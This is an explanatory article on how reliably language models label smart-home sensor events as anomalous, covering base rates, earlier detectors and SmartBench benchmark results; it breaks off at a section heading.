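# Language models as classifiers of smart-home sensor events: how reliable the labels and explanations are

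## How a sensor event becomes a label

A smart home has networked devices on its doors, lights, locks, heating and alarms that send reports to a hub or to a company's servers. These reports form an event log. For years, engineers have written software that searches such logs for faults, accidents and break-ins. In a newer approach, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, labels the log "normal" or "anomalous" and gives a reason in plain English. The label may be wrong, and the reason may name a cause, such as a burglar or a hacked lock, that the log does not establish. Both errors matter much more when the labels are used for home security than when they are used to control lighting.

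### What the sensors record

A sensor event is one timestamped record from one device. *Effective Anomaly Detection in Smart Home by Integrating Event Time Intervals* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reduces the log of SmartThings, a widely used home platform, to three columns: timestamp, device and value. For example, a motion sensor turns "active" at 13:00:01, and a light turns "on" a second later. Some devices have only two values (a door is open or closed), while others, such as thermometers and power meters, give continuous readings.

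Here is a short log of the kind that a classifier might receive:

| Time | Device | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 02:47 | back door contact sensor | open |
| no event | kitchen motion sensor | no motion |
| 02:48 | back door contact sensor | closed |

Only two of these lines are sensor events. A typical motion sensor sends a message when something warm moves across its field of view and sends nothing otherwise, so some program inferred "no motion" from the lack of messages. Messages can also be missing for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues point out that a motion sensor with a flat battery drops off the network and leaves no record, and that radio interference can delay a message long enough to put the log in the wrong order.

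Messages that do arrive can be false. Fu, Zeng and Du (2021), in *HAWatcher*, found complaints on the SmartThings user forum about phantom motion and door-knock events, presence sensors that updated late, and lights and plugs that switched themselves on at night. They also describe a fault that does not appear in the log. A smart plug with a broken relay accepts the "off" command and reports "off", but current keeps flowing to the heater plugged into it.

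The log also doesn't record who did something or why. Jiang and colleagues give the usual sequence for a resident coming home: presence tag detected, lock opened, front door opened, hallway motion, door closed, hallway still. An intruder carrying a stolen tag would produce the same six events in the same order. *ARGUS* (Rieger, Miettinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with commands. An attacker who has taken over a resident's phone app unlocks the door with the same command the resident uses, and the network traffic looks the same. Only the context differs: whether anyone is home, whether it is night, and what the other devices are doing.

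### From signal to answer

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2024) describes the full process by which its system, ADL-LLM, turns sensor data into labels for ordinary activities such as cooking or showering. A classifier that looks for anomalies goes through much the same steps, most of which discard or add information.

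The first step turns signals into device states. This is easy for a door, since the sensor's magnet is either next to its switch or away from it. Continuous readings have to be divided into categories. ADL-LLM applies a threshold to a plug's power draw to decide whether the appliance is on, and sorts temperatures into ranges, so 18 °C and 19 °C can count as different states. It then pairs each "on" event with the next "off" event to get a state with a start and end time, such as "back door open from 02:47 to 02:48". With timestamps rounded to the minute, the door could have been open for anywhere from one second to nearly two minutes. Rieger and colleagues instead rebuild the state of every device in the home each time an event arrives, which gives a series of snapshots.

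Next, the program divides time into windows. For one of their datasets, Civitarese and colleagues used 60-second windows that overlapped by 80 per cent, so a new window began every 12 seconds. A door that stood open for a minute would fall into about ten windows, and the model would label each one separately. A rule then has to combine those labels into one alert or none. Each window also leaves out anything that happened outside its 60 seconds, such as events in the house at 02:40.

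The next step is to convert the event to text. ADL-LLM describes events from the resident's side, as in "the subject opened the fridge", because such sentences are probably more common in a language model's training text than sentences about magnetic sensors. The design assumes one occupant, or sensors good enough to tell occupants apart. This suits ADL-LLM's purpose better than it would suit a burglar alarm. Applied to the back door, the same template would produce "the subject opened the back door", which identifies the resident as the person who opened it even if someone else did. A plain record of device and value avoids this problem. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test set of normal and anomalous home data, uses such records, each with a timestamp, device, status and room, and adds a one-line household profile.

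The text goes into a prompt along with instructions. The receiving program is normally an instruction-tuned model, meaning a language model that its developer has trained further to follow written requests. A prompt for the running log might look like this:

```
Household: two adults, normally asleep 23:00-06:30.
Sensors: contact sensor on back door; motion sensor in kitchen.
         The back door opens into the kitchen.
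Window:  02:40-02:55
  02:47  back_door       open
  02:48  back_door       closed
         kitchen_motion  no events in this window
Decide whether this window is normal or anomalous.
Return JSON with the fields: label, devices, explanation.
```

Someone entered everything in the first three lines on a form when the system was installed. That information may be out of date, but it still affects the model's answer. In an example from Civitarese and colleagues, the window includes someone closing a pantry drawer at about 5:11 pm. When the prompt listed the home's monitored appliances, the model correctly chose "preparing cold meal", and its explanation cited the lack of any sign that the stove was in use. Without the list, it chose "preparing hot meal", and its explanation was that people commonly do this in kitchens.

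For the back door, a model could plausibly return:

```
{"label": "anomaly",
 "devices": ["back_door"],
 "explanation": "The back door opened at 02:47, when the household
   is normally asleep, and no motion followed in the kitchen.
   Someone may have tried to enter and then left. Check the lock."}
```

Finally, code extracts the label from the model's output, which does not always match one of the permitted labels. ADL-LLM occasionally received "preparing midnight snack" where the list allowed only "snacking", and its parser then picked the listed label whose numerical representation was closest to that of the output. This does little harm when the labels are activities, but in a security classifier with two labels, it would turn "cannot tell from this data" into either "normal" or "anomaly". Such an abstention is preserved only if the designer has included a label for it.

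### Unusual, caused by, dangerous

The sample answer combines claims that need different evidence. "The back door opened when the household is normally asleep" is a claim that something is unusual, and it is true given the times in the log and an accurate household profile. "Someone may have tried to enter" is a claim about the cause, and "Check the lock" presupposes a threat.

In detection research, an anomaly is only the first of these, an event or state that departs from what is expected. It need not be dangerous or intended. A claim about cause or threat is a security conclusion, and it requires evidence that separates one cause from another. The two events at the back door are compatible with several causes, from a resident stepping outside to a loose sensor. An explanation that gives a cause the data does not establish is unsupported, even if it later turns out to be true. Hedging with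 "may" weakens the claim but still gives the reader only one of the possible causes.

The practice of labelling unusual events as dangerous did not begin with language models. ARGUS, Rieger and colleagues' detector, scores every event by how badly it fits the home's usual pattern. It labels events at or below a threshold "benign" and those above it "malicious", with no separate check for malice.

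### Counting the errors

Most of the evidence on these classifiers comes as a handful of ratios, all computed from the same four counts. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 windows from a home, of which 20 contain a true anomaly. (The numbers are invented.)

| | True anomaly | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

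Recall is the share of true anomalies that the classifier flags (16 of 20, or 80 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true anomalies (16 of 65, or about 25 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the classifier flags (49 of 980, or 5 per cent). Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, but a low false positive rate does not mean that most alerts are correct. About three in four alerts here are false because normal cases outnumber anomalies by 49 to 1. The base rate is the share of true anomalies among all cases, here 2 per cent.

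The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.38 here. It gives missed anomalies and false alarms equal weight, though most people would consider missing smoke worse than a false alarm. Accuracy is even less informative, because a classifier that never raised an alert would be right in 98 per cent of windows, compared with 94.7 per cent for this one.

Definitions also vary between papers. Fu and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" that divides false alarms by all events, whereas the false positive rate divides them by normal events only. The two rates are nearly equal when anomalies are rare, but on a test set that is half anomalies, the false alarm rate would be about half the false positive rate.

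### Detectors that learn one home

The systems that came before language models learn what is regular in a particular home and flag departures from it.

HAWatcher, from Fu and colleagues, learns two kinds of human-readable rules. In one, an event should be followed by another within 60 seconds. In the other, a certain state should already hold when an event happens. The program proposes candidate rules based on the types of device, the rooms they are in and the home's automation settings, then keeps those that a statistical test supports on three weeks of logs. In the largest of four homes, with 23 devices, it proposed 2,398 candidates. The test accepted 146, and 130 remained after the program removed those that clashed with the automations. One of the remaining rules was that when the front door closes, the motion sensor near it should be active. If the program had learned the same rule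 for a home's back door, it would flag the 02:48 event and could report exactly which rule the event broke.

The researchers then injected 24 kinds of fault and attack into that home's data and devices. HAWatcher detected them with an average precision of 97.8 per cent and a recall of 94.1 per cent. The 13 alarms in the test week that nobody had staged matter more to a householder. Nine came from sensors that reported late. The other four, which Fu and colleagues count as false, came from the residents' own behaviour. In one case they stood outside for more than a minute before opening the front door, and in another they left it open for a while and then shut it. The second event broke the rule about door and motion because it was unusual for the home, but it was harmless.

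ARGUS replaces readable rules with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then approximately rebuilds it. Rieger and colleagues train it only on ordinary data from one home, in runs of 16 snapshots. It therefore rebuilds ordinary sequences more accurately than strange ones, and the size of the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. Each day, the program adds a fifth of the day's range to the day's largest error to get a candidate value C, then sets the new threshold to 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times C. A strange day that passes without correction therefore makes the detector slightly less sensitive the next day.

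After seven days of training in each of five homes, ARGUS detected staged attacks, such as a door opening while everyone was out, with an F1 score of at least 99.64 per cent and a false positive rate of at most 0.03 per cent. Later work suggests that this performance depends on the kind of anomaly. In *Make Your Home Safe*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024) inserted ten kinds of anomaly into three other datasets and tested a version of ARGUS on them. Its F1 score was still about 0.99 when one device switched rapidly on and off, but fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 for timing anomalies, where a device operates at the wrong hour or for too long. These results deserve some caution because they came from the builders of a competing system.

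Their own detector, SmartGuard, is also an autoencoder, but it encodes the hour, the day of the week and how long each device stays in a state, as well as the order of events. It scored 0.95 or higher on every kind of anomaly in all three datasets. When Xiao and colleagues removed the timing information, its score on wrong-hour anomalies in one dataset dropped from 0.99 to 0.68. Timing also matters in the back door log, where a door opening and then closing is an ordinary sequence and is odd mostly because of when it happened. However, SmartGuard sets its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for normal validation data, so about one normal sequence in twenty exceeds it by design.

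### Why language models, and in what role

All of these detectors need a period of clean data from the home before they can work. When Fu and colleagues trained HAWatcher on three days of data instead of fifteen, false alarms in the test week rose from 4 to 212. Systems that name activities usually need labelled data as well, so someone has to record what the resident was doing at each moment, which Civitarese and colleagues describe as intrusive and costly. A language model can start on the first day because it has learned from its training text that people cook near stoves and mostly sleep at three in the morning. It also produces a sentence that a resident can read, whereas an autoencoder produces a number. However, it has no history of the particular home except what the prompt supplies.

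In a zero-shot design, the language model receives instructions and the current data, with no solved examples. A few-shot design adds some. ADL-LLM's few-shot version keeps a pool of labelled windows and adds those whose text most resembles the current window to the prompt; seven examples worked best. For the back door, the examples could be earlier night-time openings, each with a note of what it turned out to be. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on labelled sensor data, so this approach again requires labels.

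Another arrangement leaves detection to a conventional program and uses the language model only to put the result into words, which can in principle be checked against the detector's output. In practice, the model tends to get a larger role. *An AI-Based System Utilizing IoT-Enabled Ambient Sensors and LLMs* (Sun and Ortiz, 2024) describes an early prototype in which a small neural network recognises 20 simple activities and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, interprets their order. Given the sequence of brushing teeth, washing hands, pouring water and eating, GPT-4 responded "forgetting medication", although nothing in those four activities shows that the person had any medication to take. The neural network also recognised pouring water with an F1 score of only 0.48, but the sequence given to GPT-4 did not include that uncertainty.

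The most ambitious design is an agent, a language model that can issue commands and act on the results. The home agents that Zou and colleagues survey, such as Sasha and IoTGPT, carry out residents' requests. An agent that investigated alarms would use the same access to devices to gather data. After the 02:47 event, it could look up whether the door was locked at midnight, whether the hallway sensor had fired at 02:46, and when the kitchen sensor last sent anything. Unlike the other designs, which are limited to the data in the prompt, an agent can retrieve more if a device in the home recorded it.

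### The 2024 zero-shot study

An early test of ADL-LLM made this approach look promising. Civitarese and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5, an inexpensive OpenAI model, on two public datasets. UCI ADL covers 35 days in the homes of two people. MARBLE contains recordings of 12 people doing everyday activities in an instrumented home, with sensors on drawers, chairs and appliances and a smartwatch that located the wearer by room. For comparison, the researchers trained three neural networks on 30 per cent of each dataset, then tested them and ADL-LLM on the remaining 70 per cent. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over activities, weighted towards common activities.

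| Dataset | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Best trained network | GPT-3.5, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI ADL, Home A | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| UCI ADL, Home B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| MARBLE | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Without training data, the language model came within three points of networks trained on the same people. It did better on some activities that were too rare for the networks to learn. In MARBLE, it scored 0.71 on leaving home, while the best network scored zero. GPT-4o, a stronger model, raised the MARBLE average to 0.84. Both models are old, and current ones may well do better.

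The scores depend heavily on how the events are converted to text. The last column of the table shows results for an earlier prompt design, with a bare description of the events and minimal instructions, which scored 33 to 40 points lower with the same model. Removing the request to "reason step by step" changed the scores by a point at most, but the written reasoning made mistakes easier to diagnose. In one wrong answer, the reasoning was that a person was leaving home because they had got up from the couch.

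Errors clustered where sensors were missing. MARBLE has no sensor on the front door, and the model sometimes labelled people who were leaving home as entering it, since the only evidence was movement in the hall. Setting the table, which uses the same drawers as clearing it, scored 0.13. The researchers chose well-instrumented datasets because, in preliminary trials, the models could not reliably recognise activities from mostly motion-sensor data. A home with one contact sensor and one motion sensor at the back would produce data more like that used in those trials than like MARBLE.

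The task was also easier than anomaly detection. For each window, the model had to choose exactly one activity from a list of about ten that always included the correct answer. People often write about these activities, so general knowledge of how people live helps a model choose correctly. To decide whether a door opening at 02:47 is unusual for one household, a classifier also needs to know what that household does at night.

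## What a sensor log can and cannot establish

A classifier with perfect information about a household's habits could identify a back door opening at 02:47 as unusual. It could not determine from the log why the door opened, because several different causes would leave the same record. A better model would not remove this limit, which comes from the data. True anomalies are also rare, which limits how far anyone should believe an alert.

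### Several causes, one log

In the running example, the back door opens at 02:47 and closes at 02:48, and the kitchen motion sensor sends nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute deviant logs to faulty devices, long delays, intruders and residents behaving unusually. Any of these could have produced this log, and so could a false message from an attacker.

| Possible cause | How it would leave this log | What would help to separate it |
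|---|---|---|
| A resident steps outside | The kitchen sensor misses the resident crossing the room | Motion in the bedroom or hall just before 02:47; the resident's own account |
| A resident lets a pet out | The same, but the person stays indoors | A second opening soon afterwards; a tag on the pet's collar |
| Loose magnet on the door sensor | The magnet shifts and the door never moves | A vibration sensor on the door; the same blip at other odd hours |
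| Low battery in the kitchen sensor | Someone crosses the kitchen and the sensor sends nothing | The battery level; the time of the sensor's last message |
| Delayed message | The door opened earlier in the evening, or the kitchen message arrives after the window has ended | The device's own clock, compared with the hub's; late arrivals |
| An intruder | Someone opens the door from outside and does not cross the kitchen | Camera footage; signs of force; the lock's history |
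| A forged event | An attacker sends both door messages and the door stays shut | A separate sensor that the attacker does not control |

The low battery explains only the missing motion, so a full explanation of the log still needs somebody at the door. The missing motion is the most suggestive part of the log because a resident going out would normally cross the kitchen, while someone trying the door from outside would not need to. If the kitchen sensor was dead, the missing motion is not evidence that the person was outside.

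A dead motion sensor is also hard to spot. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments*, Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) report on more than 1,200 sensors they installed in over 20 homes. Their motion sensors sent data only when somebody moved, so the researchers counted one as down only after 36 hours without a message. A classifier that reads a 15-minute window has no comparable way to tell an empty kitchen from a flat battery.

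Sensor faults are common. Hnat and colleagues ran over 500 sensors in half a dozen houses and had only one day without a sensor failure in several months. Guests and cleaners knocked many sensors out of place, and in one house a robotic vacuum cleaner kept pulling out plugs. An ordinary home has far fewer sensors, but if each lasts a year on average, a home with 20 would have a failure about every 18 days.

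Some faults also resemble attacks. *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes a window shade that acknowledged commands without carrying them out, and a radiator valve that heated constantly because of a blocked pin. A hacked device could have produced the same mismatch between what the system recorded and what happened in the room.

Bayes' rule shows what a log can contribute to a choice between two causes, A and B:

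```
P(A | log)     P(log | A)     P(A)
----------  =  ----------  x  ----
P(B | log)     P(log | B)     P(B)
```

The left side is how many times more probable A is than B, given the log. The first factor on the right compares how well the two causes predict the log, and the second compares how common they were beforehand. If a loose magnet and a forged pair of messages predict the door record equally well, the first factor is 1 and the log doesn't change their relative probability.

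When two different events produce the same log, a classifier will give the same answer for both, or the same spread of answers if its output is partly random. If it always answers "intruder" to that log, its accuracy will equal the share of such cases that involve an intruder, however well it reasons. A more capable model may better estimate how likely an intruder is, but it cannot recover a difference between the events that no sensor recorded.

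### Base rates and the worth of an alert

A classifier can label an event an "anomaly" without giving a cause. How often that label is right depends on the base rate of anomalies as well as on the classifier.

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N cases, bN are anomalies, and the classifier flags rbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N cases are normal, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is therefore:

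```
precision = rb / (rb + f(1 - b))
```

Here Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged case is a true anomaly. The table uses the recall of 68.9 per cent and false positive rate of 5.5 per cent that Zou and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on snapshots, half of which were anomalous.

| Share of cases that are anomalies | Precision | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92.6% | 0.08 |
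| 1 in 10 | 58% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 80 |

Every row uses the same classifier. Its alerts are nearly always right on the balanced test set but nearly always wrong in a home where one snapshot in 1,000 is anomalous. This assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in the home as in the test, which may not be true. A newer model would have different rates, but the same formula would apply.

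A home that sends a snapshot every 15 minutes produces 96 a day. If almost all are normal, a 5.5 per cent false positive rate gives about five false alarms a day. If one snapshot in 1,000 is anomalous, a true anomaly occurs about every ten days, and the classifier misses three in ten of those. The false alarms would probably come in runs, since a snapshot at 14:15 looks much like the one at 14:00. Software could merge each run into one notification, which would interrupt the resident less often but would not make the first alert more reliable.

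At an anomaly rate of 1 in 1,000, catching every anomaly would raise the classifier's precision only from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth instead would raise it to 11 per cent. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent, some 80 times lower than the measured rate. Rieger and colleagues reported a rate of 0.03 per cent for ARGUS, their detector trained on each home, which would be low enough if it held up outside their five test homes.

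Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, first made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor, at a time when designers mostly worried about missing attacks. The base-rate fallacy means judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the event is.

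*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000, journal version) describes a site with a few dozen computers that produce a million log records a day. Axelsson groups these into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that catches both needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a detector with a recall of 70 per cent still has 58 per cent real alarms. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that people will have stopped caring about them by then.

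Axelsson assumed these frequencies and called for others to measure them. The prediction about people was also partly a guess, based on studies of operators in power stations and mills. Hnat and colleagues later had the same trouble with their first maintenance alert system, which emailed them whenever a sensor seemed to fail. So many of the emails were false or concerned temporary faults that the researchers ignored them.

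Conventional burglar alarms give a rough idea of how often an alert means a real break-in. *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2002), a guide for US police, put the false share of alarm calls at 94 to 98 per cent. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* page counts about 13,000 burglar alarm calls from monitoring companies in 2023, of which less than 4 per cent involved a confirmed crime. Owners or employees had set off most of them by tripping a sensor. In Pittsburgh, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false*, nearly 9,100 calls in the same year led to 39 police reports, and only six of those involved a real alarm, a break-in or a suspect nearby. Some of the other calls may have been real attempts that left no trace, so the share of real alarms could be somewhat higher.

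These figures are for crimes, which are much rarer than anomalies. Suppose a home has one break-in every ten years, and it shows up in only one of the roughly 350,000 snapshots the home produces in that time. At the rates above, for each break-in it caught, the classifier would raise roughly 28,000 alerts when there was no break-in. Many of those alerts might still be correct as reports of something unusual, such as a tap left running.

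Axelsson's single-event assumption may not hold for an attack that lasts. A burglar who spends half an hour indoors would appear in two or three snapshots and set off several sensors, and an intruder using a stolen password may also leave many suspicious records. Axelsson accepts this point about impostors on a network. The answer therefore depends on whether snapshots or break-ins are counted, and a base rate per snapshot should not be combined with a recall per break-in.

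The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that a snapshot is normal. If one snapshot in 1,000 is anomalous, about one in 3,000 of the unflagged snapshots is anomalous. That rate is low mostly because anomalies are rare. With a classifier that never flagged anything, it would still be only 1 in 1,000.

### From "unusual" to "hostile"

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detectors, a popular subject of network security research, were so little used on working networks. One reason they gave was the consequences of the errors that Axelsson described. Another was that most studies stopped once a detector had correctly found a deviation, while network operators also need to know what the deviation means and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson called this missing step the "semantic gap".

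"Outside the Closed World" explains that developers train an anomaly detector on normal activity and treat whatever does not fit as suspect. This works for finding attacks only if the training data covers everything harmless, which is the "closed world" of the title. Real networks keep producing harmless activity that nobody has seen before. When the detector flags some of it, it has correctly identified a departure from the learned pattern, but the operator was looking for attacks and calls it a false alarm.

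The back door fits this description closely. A detector that has learned that the door stays shut between 23:00 and 06:30 is right to flag an opening at 02:47, even if it was only a resident going outside. A test of anomaly detection would count that flag as a success, but this would not show whether a warning about a break-in was justified.

Sommer and Paxson also point out that sites have different rules, so the same traffic can be acceptable on one network and a breach on another. The equivalent in a home might be a teenager who comes in at 02:47. Whether that calls for an alert depends on what the family has agreed, which the sensor data doesn't include.

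An autoencoder gives only a score, so readers can see that the event still needs interpreting. A language model can also write "someone may have tried to enter", which reads like the interpretation that Sommer and Paxson found missing, even when nothing in the input favours that cause.

Hostile acts can also look ordinary. Jiang and colleagues hope to detect an intruder who follows a resident's usual sequence of events by measuring the time between events. They suggest that a resident shuts the front door straight after coming in, while an intruder may leave it open until he leaves. But a resident carrying in shopping may also leave the door open, and a careful intruder may shut it.

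Danger can also arise without an intruder. In another example from the same paper, a resident falls in the bathroom. The log shows the door opening, motion, and the door closing, but none of the events that usually follow. A dead sensor could leave the same gap. A household would want to know about a fall at once but could leave a dead sensor until the weekend.

### Normal for whom

Whether the door opening is unusual, as assumed so far, depends on the household. If a resident is a nurse who gets home at 2:45 a.m., the event is routine, and a door opening at 2 p.m., when the nurse is asleep, may be unusual. If the family is on holiday, even a door opening at 6:30 p.m. deserves attention. Guests can change the pattern for a week, and a new baby can change it for much longer.

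A general language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people live, but it has no data on this particular household. Without further information, its labels reflect something like an average over many homes, which is especially misleading for rare events. In an invented example of 100 households, somebody opens the back door at about 02:47 every night in two of them, and one night in a hundred in each of the other 98. On a typical night, the first group produces two openings and the second about one, so about two-thirds of these "unusual" events come from homes where they are normal. A model that flags all of them as unusual would be wrong in those two homes every night, even though the assumption that most people are asleep at that hour is correct.

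The test set from Zou and colleagues includes one-line household profiles, such as a night-shift worker or a family on vacation. These profiles help with the obvious cases, but they would not cover the night worker's week off or a neighbour who comes in to feed the cat while the family is away.

The older solution is to learn what is normal from the home itself. Jiang and colleagues did this for one resident over ten days, with about 50 examples of each of three activities. Ten days may not include a guest, an illness or a holiday, so the first of each will look anomalous. A longer record doesn't fully solve this, because Hnat and colleagues found that patterns within the same home "change dramatically over the course of weeks, months, and even years". A detector can keep learning, but it then needs some way to distinguish a new habit from a problem.

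### What can narrow the causes

Sensor logs are still useful. These limits apply to a particular set of data, and more data can remove some of the ambiguity.

A little context in the prompt can help distinguish between possible causes. If a calendar entry shows that both residents are abroad, a resident stepping outside becomes a very unlikely explanation. A low-battery warning from the kitchen sensor an hour earlier makes the missing motion uninformative. A model with general knowledge of how contact sensors work can also list a loose magnet as a possible cause, which HAWatcher's rules about events could not do. The model may also be able to estimate roughly how common each cause is, but its estimates could be skewed because people write more about burglars than about loose magnets.

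Several sensors together can establish physical facts that a single sensor cannot. Birnbach and colleagues put 48 sensors in an office that four people used for two weeks, and trained a program to check reported events against their physical effects. A closing door, for example, shook an accelerometer, changed the light, made a noise and registered on an air-pressure sensor inside the office fridge. In the test data, the program accepted all 177 door closings and 179 openings as real and rejected every false report placed at other times. It made no errors on 9 of the 22 types of event, including these two. A similar set-up at the back door could largely rule out the loose magnet as an explanation. It would show that the door had moved, but not whether a resident or a stranger had moved it.

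Hnat and colleagues inferred why sensors had gone silent from which ones stopped together. They attributed long outages of a single battery-powered sensor to its battery, and simultaneous outages of all mains-powered devices to a power cut. A classifier with access to all the devices could apply the same reasoning before suggesting that someone had disabled the kitchen sensor.

Repeated evidence can also overcome a low base rate, provided that it is independent. Suppose two detectors watch the same home, both with a recall of 68.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 5.5 per cent, and one snapshot in 1,000 is anomalous. Each flag multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 0.689/0.055, or about 12.5:

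| Flags | Odds of an anomaly | Precision | Recall if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 999 | | |
| One detector | 12.5 to 999 | 1.2% | 69% |
| Two detectors | 157 to 999 | 14% | 47% |
| Three detectors | 1,966 to 999 | 66% | 33% |

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms from five a day to about two a week. Requiring a third to agree reduces them to one every two months. But each added requirement gives the system another chance to miss a true anomaly, as the last column shows. More missed anomalies may be acceptable for heating notices but would not be for smoke alarms.

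Independence here means that when nothing is wrong, a false alarm from one detector does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. This condition is hard to meet, because a single harmless event, such as a guest getting up in the night, can trigger both the door detector and the hall detector. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, two flags raise precision to only about 1.7 per cent, instead of 14 per cent. Asking the same model twice about the same snapshot is likely to be even worse. Devices that seem separate can also fail together. Hnat and colleagues found that the batteries in their sensors tended to run down at around the same time.

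Waiting can provide more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from Axelsson's problem and proposes waiting-time policies, under which a company can delay its response to a signal. At the back door, a few minutes' wait might reveal a second opening as the dog comes in, or motion upstairs. The delay does far more harm if the cause is a burglar than if it is a loose magnet.

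Police forces have arrived at similar rules from experience. Pittsburgh's officers now respond to burglar alarms that someone can verify, and to "multiple progressive alarm activations", according to CBS News. Activations at a door, then in a hall, then on a staircase would presumably qualify. That sequence is strong evidence of an intruder in an empty house, but a resident going back to bed would also produce it. Bosch (2024) reported in the security trade press that, from 1 October 2024, Seattle police would send officers to a monitored alarm only if video, audio, a panic alarm or an eyewitness account supported it. The two door messages at 02:47 and 02:48 would not meet that requirement.

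## Benchmark experiments on smart-home events

The recall and false positive rate in the calculations above come from SmartBench, which Zou and colleagues published in March 2026 and which is the most direct test so far of language models as classifiers of smart-home data. Most of the models did badly, but it is harder to tell how badly, because the paper ranks them mainly by F1 score, and a program that flags everything gets a fairly high F1 on this test set.

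### Building SmartBench

SmartBench has 4,400 samples, half normal and half anomalous. Of these, 2,000 are snapshots, which give the states of 62 devices at one moment along with the time, the weather and indoor readings such as temperature. The other 2,400 are sequences of 20 to 4,732 sensor events, about 400 on average, each with its duration and a one-line household profile. The model must either answer "normal" or name the devices at fault and give a reason.

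The anomalies fall into 15 categories. Six apply to snapshots: broken devices, safety hazards such as a door left unlocked while everyone is out, impossible readings, heating or cooling that works against the conditions in the room, activity in a supposedly empty home, and combinations of warning signs. The nine for sequences also include faults and hazards, but add problems that only show up over time, such as events in the wrong order, a drifting sensor or a lost network connection. In one published example, the record shows "on" events for a kitchen tap at 07:15, 08:41 and 10:11 but no "off" event. The reference explanation is that the resident may have forgotten to turn it off, although a lost "off" message would leave the same record.

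Some of the normal data comes from real homes, mainly recordings that Rieger and colleagues made for ARGUS. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote the rest from short scenarios. In one, an office worker gets home at about 18:30, unlocks the door and switches on the lights, air conditioner, humidifier and television within ten minutes. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then checked the sequences for impossible states, odd timestamps and departures from the scenario, and people corrected those it flagged. Zou and colleagues reviewed 200 of the synthetic sequences by hand, and 197 passed. GPT-5 mini had flagged 39 of the 200, so GPT-5's first drafts were wrong fairly often.

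The researchers created the anomalies by editing normal samples, not by breaking devices or entering houses. For snapshots, they changed as few states as possible, for example by setting the air conditioner and the heater in one room to run together. For sequences, they wrote short anomalous fragments by hand and worked them into normal logs by inserting, deleting or delaying events, or by altering readings. Each anomalous sequence therefore has a normal counterpart that differs only in the edit.

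### Detection results

The table gives the results, in per cent, for the ten models in the main comparison. The newest is a preview of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026.

| Model | Snapshots: recall | False positive rate | F1 | Sequences: recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 29.7 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 59.2 | 66.8 |
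| GPT-5 | 68.9 | 5.5 | 79.0 | 48.8 | 22.2 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 47.2 | 73.5 | 91.0 | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.9 | 35.3 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5 | 21.9 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 64.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 41.8 | 68.6 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.7 | 18.0 | 60.1 | 44.5 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
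| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.1 | 7.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 43.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3 | 37.5 | 46.2 | 61.7 | 54.0 | 57.2 |

On snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro found more of the anomalies than GPT-5 did but flagged nearly a third of the normal samples. On sequences, no model had both decent recall and a tolerable number of false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 flagged the fewest normal sequences but missed more than half of the anomalies.

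Claude Sonnet 4 did particularly poorly on sequences with safety hazards and occupancy anomalies, and DeepSeek-V3 did worst on occupancy anomalies. A security system would most need to classify these categories correctly, because they include leaks, unauthorised entries and activity that doesn't match who should be home.

Zou and colleagues wrongly define the false positive rate as the proportion of flagged samples that are really normal, which is 1 minus precision. The rates they report follow the usual definition, the proportion of normal samples that are flagged. For GPT-5 on snapshots, their definition would give 7.4 per cent, while the usual one gives the reported 5.5 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on sequences, their definition would give 46.2 per cent, while the usual one gives the reported 78.2 per cent, allowing for rounding.

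### F1 against flagging everything

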